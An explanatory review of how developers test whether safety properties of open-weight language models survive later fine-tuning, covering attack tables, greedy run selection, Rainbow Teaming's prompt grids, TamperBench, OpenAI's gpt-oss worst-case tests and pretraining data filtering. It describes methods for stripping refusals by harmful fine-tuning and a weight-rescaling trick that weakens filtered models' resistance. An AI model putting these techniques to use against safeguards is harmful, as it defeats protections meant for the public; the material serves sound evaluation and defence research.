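Three components explained 89% of the variation in attack success, so the 11 attacks overlap a great deal. Three attacks may still not be enough, because each component can mix all 11 attacks and the remaining 11% of the variation may include a rare failure that matters. The 65 models also come from only eight methods, so they are less varied than one might expect from 65 models.

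Che and colleagues then arranged the attacks in a tree, joining those with the most similar results first. Attacks that used the same type of algorithm mostly clustered together. Results from the prompt attacks were closely correlated, at 0.78 to 0.97. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were exceptions, clustering with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients.

The first principal component separated the two harmful fine-tunings from the other nine attacks. Results also varied widely among the harmful fine-tunings, and LoRA and full-weight training resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled attacks on activations. One prompt attack might therefore represent several others fairly well, but a developer concerned about harmful fine-tuning should test more than one version of it.

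### Predicting and bounding

A test run can be useful by predicting another attack, bounding it, or both. It predicts the attack if models that do badly on the test run also tend to do badly on the attack. It bounds the attack if it does at least as much damage to every model as the attack does.

Asking a model harmful questions directly can predict how it will rank against other models under stronger attacks, but doesn't bound how often those attacks will succeed. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared direct questions with a combination of six prompt attacks that tried 727 prompts for each harmful request. Across models from six families, direct questions usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the combined attacks broke almost every time. They still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the combined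 attacks did (rank correlation 0.94), and took about a second per request instead of almost half an hour. Beyer and colleagues found that the ranking needs at least 50 requests, because with fewer a fairly robust model may score zero by chance.

Such a test would help a developer choose among versions of a model, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release one, since a model with a 2% attack success rate on the test might have a very high rate under stronger attacks.

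In Che and colleagues' experiments, harmless fine-tuning, pruning and attacks on activations predicted the success of prompt attacks. The prompt attacks could stand in for unforeseen attacks because the researchers had kept them out of the models' training. Harmful fine-tuning was better for setting an upper bound on the damage from prompt attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of its LoRA and full-weight versions did at least as much damage as the best prompt attack.

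The bound is often loose. For the first four methods in the table, tampering raised accuracy to between 57% and 71%, while the best prompt attack reached only 28% to 38%. Tampering results also don't always predict which method resists prompts better. RMU was more vulnerable than RR to prompts but less vulnerable to tampering.

Che and colleagues checked both findings with a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Harmful fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so it gives a useful cautious estimate of the attack's success but not a guaranteed upper bound. The correlations were weaker than before, though harmless fine-tuning and pruning still had some predictive value.

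They also tried to predict scores on a different biology test from the Institute. After they allowed for each model's WMDP score, most tampering attacks had little predictive value. A developer who protects several safety properties may therefore need a separate table for each.

A smaller experiment on refusals, using nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave mixed results. Eight of the nine had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because nine models can vary along at most eight components. Harmful fine-tuning did at least as much damage as the best of five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, but the sample was too small to show whether it predicted the prompt attacks' success. Tampering results did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack, but didn't generally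 exceed it.

### Combining several predictors

A developer can also combine several test results to predict the worst case. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that estimated a model's vulnerability to the most successful prompt attack from its results under a few other attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method they had excluded from the fit. When they compared larger and smaller sets of attacks, they also left out one prompt attack at a time.

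With four predictors, the best set of prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the worst case. Allowing tampering attacks into the set raised it to 0.83. Part of this gain may come from having more sets to choose from. There were six prompt attacks, including the Institute's. With one left out, the remaining five allow only five sets of four, while adding the six tampering attacks to those five allows 330. The best of 330 sets would probably have a higher correlation than the best of five even if tampering results carried no special information.

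The five most accurate sets of three all combined prompt attacks with some form of tampering, which is further evidence for mixing families. Three of the five included harmful LoRA training. The five sets' typical errors were within 5% of one another, so the exact choice of attacks mattered less than mixing families.

Tampering attacks gave no consistent advantage in predicting the average success of prompt attacks. Prompt attacks predicted one another well enough on average, as their high correlations would suggest. Mixing attack families therefore matters more when the target is the worst case than when it is the average.

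### The greedy rule

Once a table exists, a simple procedure can pick runs from it:

1. Choose the run that breaks the most models.
2. Cross those models off.
3. Choose the run that breaks the most of the models that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or no run breaks a new model.

Computer scientists call this a greedy rule because it takes the largest immediate gain without looking ahead. In the invented example, it picks A and crosses off models 1 to 5. It then picks C over B because C breaks three new models and B breaks none.

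The rule doesn't always find the best set, but its shortfall has a known limit. Let F(S) be the number of models that at least one run in the set S breaks. Adding a run to S never lowers F, and the gain from a particular run can only shrink as S grows, because other runs may already have broken the same models. Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing returns submodular. For k picks, the greedy rule always reaches at least

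1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the best possible total, a result from 1978 that *Approximate Submodularity and Its Implications in Discrete Optimization* (2019) reviews. That is 75% for two runs and about 67% for six, and however large k becomes it stays above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

For the proof, suppose the best k runs would break m models and the runs picked so far by the greedy rule break f. Adding all of the best k runs would break at least m − f more models, so at least one of those runs would break at least (m − f)/k more by itself. The greedy rule picks a run that does at least as well, so each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, m − f. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ times m.

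With two runs, the rule can do exactly as badly as the limit allows. Suppose one run breaks models 1 to 4, another breaks models 5 to 8 and a third breaks models 3 to 6. Each breaks four models, so the rule may start with the third. Either of the other runs then adds only two models, for a total of six, or 75% of the eight that the first two runs break together.

According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e in general unless P = NP. A developer with a small table can avoid this limit by checking every set, since there are only 462 ways to choose six attacks from 11. For the 1,728 combinations of fine-tuning settings counted earlier, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose six, so the greedy rule becomes useful, provided the developer has the resources to fill in the table.

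Runs also differ in how much compute they use. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, dealt with a similar difference among attacks on image classifiers. Their rule repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that give the largest gain per step. They proved that the resulting combination achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best combination achieves with the same total number of steps. A developer could use the same rule to decide between one long fine-tuning run and several short ones.

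The greedy guarantee applies to choosing runs that find failures, but not to choosing runs that predict other results. The usual measure of a set of predictors in a regression is R², the share of the variation that they explain. R² need not have diminishing returns, because one predictor may become useful only in combination with another. *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) proves a weaker guarantee that depends on how close R² is to being submodular. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) notes that the smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' covariance matrix gives a lower bound on this closeness. That eigenvalue is near zero when some predictors almost duplicate others, so the bound is least helpful for a table with many overlapping attacks.

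The two goals can even require different runs. In the invented example, C breaks exactly the models that A doesn't, so C's results can be predicted from A's. A and B are therefore enough to predict all three results, while A and C are not, because they don't show whether B breaks model 5. But A and C are best for exposing weak models, because together they break every model. A developer should therefore choose a goal before looking for redundant runs, since a strong correlation, positive or negative, justifies dropping a run only when the goal is prediction.

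### New models and new kinds of run

The greedy guarantee applies to models already in the table, but a developer wants to test a new one. Experiments with image classifiers suggest that a good selection can carry over to new models. Liu, Peng and Tang built two sets of attacks, using a single classifier to build each set, and applied them unchanged to 45 other defences. In all but one case, the sets found at least as many errors as the best existing combinations.

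*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) chose attacks using 17 defended classifiers and tested the selection on 13 others. The researchers measured how close the chosen attacks came to the combined result of every attack in their collection at full strength. The average for the new classifiers was within 0.4 percentage points of the average for the original 17. With the largest budget, the selection reached at least 98% of the full result on every new classifier. Some of the chosen attacks needed only a tenth or a fifth of the maximum computation. The researchers point out that giving every attack an equal share would waste computation on redundant ones.

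Both experiments held out models but not kinds of attack. Che and colleagues did hold out attacks, but only prompts. To test whether a few fine-tuning runs can represent an unfamiliar kind of fine-tuning, researchers would have to remove a whole family from the table, such as every run that uses reinforcement learning. They could then choose from the remaining runs and check whether those chosen still expose the models that reinforcement learning breaks. The variation among Che and colleagues' harmful fine-tunings suggests that predicting the effects of an unfamiliar kind of fine-tuning would be harder than predicting one prompt attack from another. All 65 of their models also came from one base model, and the pattern of overlap may differ in other model families.

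Filling in a table takes a lot of compute, but developers can share the work. Che and colleagues published 64 of their models, so a developer could try new fine-tuning runs on them. Running 16 steps on each of the 64 models takes 1,024 steps in total, so the developer with a budget of 6,000 steps could add five such runs to the table. Even very short runs can be informative for this kind of safeguard. A single step of full-weight training on biology papers without hazardous content raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

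A table helps only if the models in it differ in which runs they survive. Hossain and colleagues found that a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, was the most damaging attack on 14 of their 21 models. But the average StrongREJECT scores were similar across attacks, at 0.84 after jailbreak-tuning, 0.82 after harmful full-weight training and 0.81 after harmful LoRA training. If the developer counts any score above 0.7 as a failure, one of these attacks may break nearly every model, in which case the greedy rule will stop after one or two picks. Because that result would come from the models all being weak, it would not show that one attack is enough to test a stronger model.

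The overlap can also change when a developer trains a model against the chosen runs. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, one of them a version of TAR, to do as well as possible against a weak LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. For Qwen3-8B with the Booster defence, the StrongREJECT score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but every combination of model and defence still scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength LoRA attack. Success against the weak attack was no longer evidence of success against the strong one, although both used LoRA.

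Che and colleagues' analysis provides little evidence about this problem. TAR was the only one of their eight methods that simulated fine-tuning during training, and its results were unusual. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its hazardous accuracy by more than ten points. But the analysis weighted models by unlearning score, which gave the best TAR checkpoint less than a tenth of the influence of the best RR checkpoint, so the three components mostly describe models not trained to resist fine-tuning. A developer who uses some of the chosen runs as training proxies should therefore add the resulting models to the table and choose the test runs again.

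## Searching for the run that breaks the property

A table of past results contains only runs that somebody has tried. A developer can search for new ones, using each result to decide which run to try next. This is the usual approach in red-teaming, where a developer or an outside group attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does.

Random sampling estimates how often later training breaks a safety property, while a search looks for the worst case within the developer's limit. A single damaging run proves that the worst case is at least that bad. Finding no damaging run proves much less, because a better search might have found one and the clean-run formula doesn't cover runs chosen based on earlier ones.

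Even a random search finds bad settings fairly quickly. Forty settings drawn at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of the most damaging 7.2%. A search that uses the results of its earlier trials should do better.

### Attackers who adapt

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The principle also suits defences against fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its weights, read the published description of its defence and keep trying attacks until one works. SpecDef, for example, stops ordinary training, but an attacker who understands it can undo it by enlarging the model.

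Experiments with prompts show how much a fixed test can miss. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to collect 1,500 prompts meant to draw unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B. They trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them, and the success rate of the other 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of PAIR, a different automated attack, fell from 14% to zero. But when they repeated their own search on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

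The held-out prompts exploited the old model's weaknesses, because the search had found them by attacking that model. They still met the usual standard for a fair test, since they had not been used in the retraining. The second search used only the new model's answers. An attacker who also knew how the researchers had retrained the model might have done even better.

The equivalent mistake in fine-tuning is to find the most damaging settings on an undefended model and reuse them on the defended one. A fair test requires a new search after every change to the defence, which multiplies the number of runs.

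### A grid of attack types

A search that aims only for success can find the same weakness again and again. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in a language model that learned by reinforcement learning to write attacks on another model. The reward depended only on whether an attack worked. The measure of variety was

Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where d_b(u) is the average distance between the attacks written for request b after u training updates, judged by a separate network that compares meanings. In three runs the ratio ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attacker had lost more than a third of its original variety. Over the same period, its success rate on the first attempt rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points.

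None of the three runs met Tava's criterion for a clear loss of variety until the last of three scheduled checks, and in two of them variety first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level. The experiment used only one attacking model and 26 test requests, but its result fits a more general warning in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) that selecting attacks by a single harmfulness score can keep favoring one effective family.

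Quality-diversity methods deal with this by searching for the best solution of every kind. Rainbow Teaming is based on one of them, MAP-Elites. It sorts prompts into a grid with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other, and keeps one prompt in each of the 100 cells. The search repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
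2. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target model answers the new prompt, and another language model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell.
4. If the new answer is less safe, the new prompt takes the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against two models with weaker safety training.

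In these methods, coverage means the share of cells that contain a solution, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this subject. Samvelyan and colleagues report 97% coverage for a version of the search that looked for trivia questions a model would get wrong. When they generated each question from scratch instead of adapting earlier ones, coverage was 90% and the questions were less effective. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports coverage, the QD-Score (the summed quality of the solutions in all the cells), and the share of solutions whose quality exceeds a threshold.

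A full grid can still hold near-copies of one attack. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check from step 2, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the similarity between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means that they share nearly all their phrasing. The search had found a few effective prompts and adapted them slightly to fit every cell. High coverage is therefore good evidence of variety only if the cells separate attacks that work in different ways.

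### The axes of a grid for fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the axes could come from the ten settings that a simulated run must specify. Ten axes would be far too many, so it makes sense to use the categorical settings as axes and search over the numerical settings within each cell. The three types of data, three training objectives and two choices of weights from the opening example would give 18 cells. Within each cell, the search would vary the learning rate, schedule and length of the run, and keep the most damaging combination.

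TAR's results partly support this division. Its biology models withstood fine-tuning on new hazardous text but not fine-tuning with LoRA. The grid could put the new text in the same cell as the old, and would give LoRA cells of its own. The models were also vulnerable to low learning rates, which the search would reveal only if it tried such rates within a cell.

Coverage should be redefined here as the share of cells in which some run pushes the safety score below a set limit, which would measure the model's weakness. The share of cells tried would measure only the developer's effort, because any cell can be filled by carrying out a run of that type. A low share of cells with failures is weak evidence that the property survives later training if the developer has tried only one run per cell.

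The kind of harm could be another axis, and adding it would take little extra work. Developers can test each fine-tuned model on questions about weapons, hacking, fraud and so on, so one training run fills a whole row of cells. A developer might find that a particular kind of fine-tuning makes the model help with fraud again but not with biology.

The main obstacle is the number of runs. Each round of a fine-tuning search takes a complete training run, whereas a round of Rainbow Teaming takes a few model responses. At 1,000 steps per run, 2,000 rounds would take two million steps, and the developer with six runs has 6,000. The search could get by with fewer runs if it started each new cell with the learning rate and run length that did the most damage in a neighbouring cell, much as Rainbow Teaming rewrites a prompt that has already worked in another cell.

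### Forty trials for each kind of tampering

TamperBench combines a coarse grid of models and attacks with a search over settings in each cell. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Four attacks used either full-weight or LoRA fine-tuning, on either harmful or harmless data. Another used harmful data in French, and three were forms of jailbreak-tuning. The ninth changed the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights. That attack took seven or eight times as long as a fine-tuning run, so the researchers used one fixed setting for it. They ran 40 trials of each of the other eight attacks on every model, or 320 fine-tuning runs per model.

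A program called Optuna chose the settings, using the results of earlier trials to pick later ones. It varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range and the number of training steps from 16 to 1,024. It also varied the schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. The data, optimiser and batch size stayed fixed.

A search for the highest harmfulness score can select a model that has lost much of its general ability. With no limit on this loss, the most harmful full-weight version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 59% before the attack. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but is probably of little use to anyone. Hossain and colleagues therefore discarded every trial that cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth, then took the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

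This procedure produced the worst-case scores mentioned earlier, which exceeded 0.74 for every model and were between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Larger models were no more resistant in a test with only 30 trials of harmful LoRA training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families.

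These scores are lower limits on the true worst case. The Optuna search maximised harmfulness without accounting for the cap on lost ability, so it probably spent some trials on models that the researchers then discarded. All the fine-tuning was supervised, so it covered at most six of the 18 cells described above and left out harmful reinforcement learning, which was more damaging in earlier comparisons. The researchers also tested two of the settings they had held fixed, using 70-trial searches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Allowing two more optimisers produced no stronger attack, but increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

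Low scores also need careful interpretation, because they can reflect poor answers rather than resistance to tampering. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base, because the smaller model wrote worse answers. The two models refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time.

TAR had the clearest effect of the five published defences tested. It lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, and after malicious attacks the model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended version. But the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. The cap is relative to each model's starting score, so an attacker only had to preserve nine-tenths of that 18%.

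CRL helped against harmless fine-tuning but not against malicious attacks. Its worst-case score was 0.87, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.88. Its designers meant it to stop attacks on prompts and their internal representations, so its resistance to harmless fine-tuning was an unplanned benefit. A company that offers fine-tuning to ordinary customers might still find it worthwhile, but a developer who tested CRL only on harmless data would not learn how it performs against an attacker.

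Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven defences to three models, using the settings the defences' designers recommended. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving general ability. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to below 10%, and those models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT after malicious attacks.

### Tuning a defence against a weak proxy

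Perhaps the defences failed because their designers had prepared them for weaker attacks. That was the reason for the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened LoRA attack. At 16 examples a step, the attack's limits of 64 steps and 2% harmful data allow only about 20 harmful examples. The experiment used three models with about 8 billion weights and proceeded as follows:

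1. They ran 40 trials of the weakened attack on each undefended model and kept the most damaging settings.
2. They ran 30 trials of each defence's own settings, such as its learning rate and the amount of safety data, and kept the version that did best against that one attack.
3. They searched again for the most damaging settings of both the weakened and the full-strength attack, this time against the defended model.

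Tuning worked against the weakened attack, but the size of the effect varied. The StrongREJECT score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on the Llama-3-8B base model and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five of the six combinations of model and defence. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance, MMLU-Pro fell by 8 points instead of 14.

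Tuning the defences made almost no difference against the full-strength attack. The scores of at least 0.82 reported earlier cover both tuned defences and those left at their default settings.

The third step makes this result convincing because the researchers didn't reuse the attack that had guided the tuning. The low score of 0.07 therefore means that Booster withstood a new search within the same limits. Booster was robust to the weakened attack, but its robustness failed somewhere between that attack and the full one. The two attacks belong to the same family and differ in length and in the share of harmful data, so a developer whose grid has a cell for harmful LoRA would still miss this failure if they filled the cell with a weak run.

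A weak proxy can still eliminate bad candidates before the expensive tests begin, because a defence that fails against 64 steps of fine-tuning will almost certainly fail against 1,024. It may also be realistic for a fine-tuning service that screens its customers' data and limits the length of their runs. For published weights, the proxy should be as strong as the fine-tuning an attacker can afford.

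### Measuring the whole run

TamperBench scores a model at the end of each attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also score it along the way, because two models can end equally unsafe after resisting for very different lengths of time. At each step t they multiply a measure of safety by a measure of capability, then average the product over the T steps of the attack:

TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

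TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. The published formula omits the division by T, but the scores appear to include it, since they all lie below 1. Safety is one minus accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests.

Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, and the safety of each eventually drops from 0.75 to 0.3. The product of capability and safety falls from 0.45 to 0.18 for both, so a test at the end would rate them equal. But if the drop comes after 400 steps in one model and after 50 in the other, the first has a TRI of 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.40, and the second has a TRI of about 0.21.

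Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability before averaging over the attack, so that a model gets credit only for being safe and capable at the same time. A model that was perfectly safe but useless in the first half of the attack, and perfectly capable but unsafe in the second, would average 0.5 on each measure. Multiplying those averages would give 0.25, but the model's TRI is zero.

They tested 11 models with four full-weight attacks of 500 steps, measuring every 100 steps. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the attacks.

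| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training's small lead over the undefended model isn't good evidence that the defence works. Halving the batch size changed the undefended model's TRI by 0.022, more than four times that lead, and the comparison is between two versions of Llama. Each test also used only 100 questions.

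TAR came last, although its average safety was 0.917. That score is suspiciously high because it implies about 8% accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. Its average capability of 0.144 is also lower than guessing would normally produce. The model was probably failing to give answers in a form the program could score. Hossain and colleagues found this problem on MMLU-Pro, where 22% of the TAR model's responses failed to name an option by its letter.

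The measure also reflects how safe a model is rather than how well it stays safe, so a model that never learned much biology can score well without resisting the attack. This may partly explain how an undefended model with 1.7 billion weights came second. The measure is also an average, but an attacker who saves checkpoints during the attack can keep the most useful one. For the worst-case aim, a better summary would be the number of steps before the model first becomes both harmful and capable.

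It is still worth testing the model at intervals during each run and recording the results, which takes no extra training. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, so a developer who tests only the final checkpoint may test during one of these recoveries and miss the failure.

### OpenAI's tests before a release

TamperBench uses thousands of runs that each take fairly little compute. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI instead put a great deal of effort into a few runs. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialised data but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

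Wallace and colleagues chose their domains from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which OpenAI tracks three areas where its models might cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from the level of concern and a little extra training seemed unlikely to bring it there. Biology mattered most, because OpenAI had recently treated another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in that area. High here means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

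They assumed that refusals would not last, and confirmed it. A stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming general ability. They then tested how dangerous the model could become once it no longer refused. For biology, they continued the reinforcement learning with specialist data and a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 hacking exercises from public competitions.

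The biology training produced large gains, partly because the model no longer refused requests. Even so, it beat OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal tests, by one point, and did worse on the other three. o3 was itself below the High level. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the model was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. Cybersecurity training improved results only slightly, within the margin of error. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which more hacking exercises didn't fix. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and ways of using more computation per answer, none of which added more than four points.

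They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The argument depends on how close the few runs came to the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get further. Their comparison with other open-weight models is conservative, because they did not give those models the same malicious training. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds, since small steps could eventually take open-weight models past a dangerous threshold.

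Outside reviewers checked the method but didn't repeat the training. OpenAI says it asked them to review its work because the fine-tuning took so many resources. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could propose only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. Several concerned a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

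### Developers' claims and outside tests

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

They also found that papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other groups attack the same defences, the best hold for only around several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning methods usually fail within dozens of steps.

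Part of the gap comes from the use of different units, since 10,000 examples at 16 per step is only 625 steps. But that doesn't explain why TAR's developers had to lower their own claim, which was already in steps. Differences in seeds and settings, which overturned other published results, explain more of the gap. Incentives probably contribute too, since a defence's inventors have little reason to keep searching once their planned attacks have failed, while an outside tester succeeds by finding an attack that works.

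Several hundred fine-tuning steps are not much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether the difficulty of getting harmful data would slow attackers. They add that researchers don't yet understand in general which attack settings a thorough test needs and which are redundant.

The search must also extend beyond training, because safeguards that developers have tested only against fine-tuning can fail without any fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) both report such failures.

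## Safety properties never trained against a proxy

If a safety property comes from a method that doesn't train against proxies, a developer with six simulated fine-tuning runs can hold out all six for testing. Six randomly drawn runs without a failure put a much tighter limit on the failure rate than two would. The developer also avoids simulating attacks during training, which took a lot of compute for TAR.

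Most work of this kind changes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. A developer can leave text out of the collection or add text to it. Post-training comes afterwards and teaches the model to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests.

### Leaving hazardous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that had never learned hazardous biology. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data in two stages. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology. In the first stage, a program kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was over 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier reviewed the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the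 computation used for training.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more key terms. That removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the final part, which used higher-quality text. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so their total number of training tokens matched the unfiltered model's.

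Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second test and showed no clear loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the same 24,453 documents, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They did this twice with full-weight training and twice with LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by representation rerouting, with or without latent adversarial training. TAR's final claim rests on attacks of 500 steps, a twentieth as many, but O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was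 resource-intensive and delicate to run.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with the same settings did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, while rerouting quickly failed. The filtered models' result is expected if the filter worked, since they would have no hidden knowledge to uncover.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes 10,000 steps as the most fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance, so it should not be read as an amount the models withstood easily. The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the greater obstacle for an attacker, because creating WMDP and its training documents cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

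### What the filter doesn't prevent

A model can use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding representation rerouting made them much worse at answering with the abstract, as intended, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. A developer who ran six fine-tuning proxies but tested only what the models had memorised would miss this failure.

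Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour such as refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained without toxic text and found that they did not consistently withstand fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They think filtering works for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without special knowledge. If they are right, the developer in the opening example could use filtering to keep out hazardous biology but would need another method for refusals.

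Teaching the model false biology didn't help. The researchers rewrote the hazardous documents with errors and added them near the end of pretraining, expecting this to make the model harder to retrain. It learned slightly more slowly during attacks, but its score on hazardous biology often rose, perhaps because it still learned from the false documents what such questions tend to look like.

### The same model with rescaled weights

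*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation that filtered models are durable because they lack information. The argument uses attention, the part of a language model that weighs how much each earlier word matters for the next one by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying all the query weights by α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves every product unchanged, and therefore every answer the model gives.

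However, the rescaled model fine-tunes differently. When the query weights are α times as large, the loss is 1/α times as sensitive to a change in any of them, so plain gradient descent takes steps 1/α times as large. Measured on the original scale, query steps shrink by a factor of α² and key steps grow by the same factor, which is 64 when α = 8. The rescaling takes one pass over the weights and requires no training.

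Rosati and colleagues applied this to the *Deep Ignorance* models and then trained them on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates. The table gives percentage accuracy afterwards, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 |

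Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions and made the unfiltered model look more durable than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artefact of how the weights were scaled, though they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget. That limit matters because their runs were short and used test questions, whereas the original attack used 10,000 steps of biology text. The rescaled filtered model was still six points behind on held-out questions, but that gap is about as large as the variation between seeds. The filtered model's 45.3% is also close to what it could get by choosing the longest answer, so it may have learned that shortcut and little biology.

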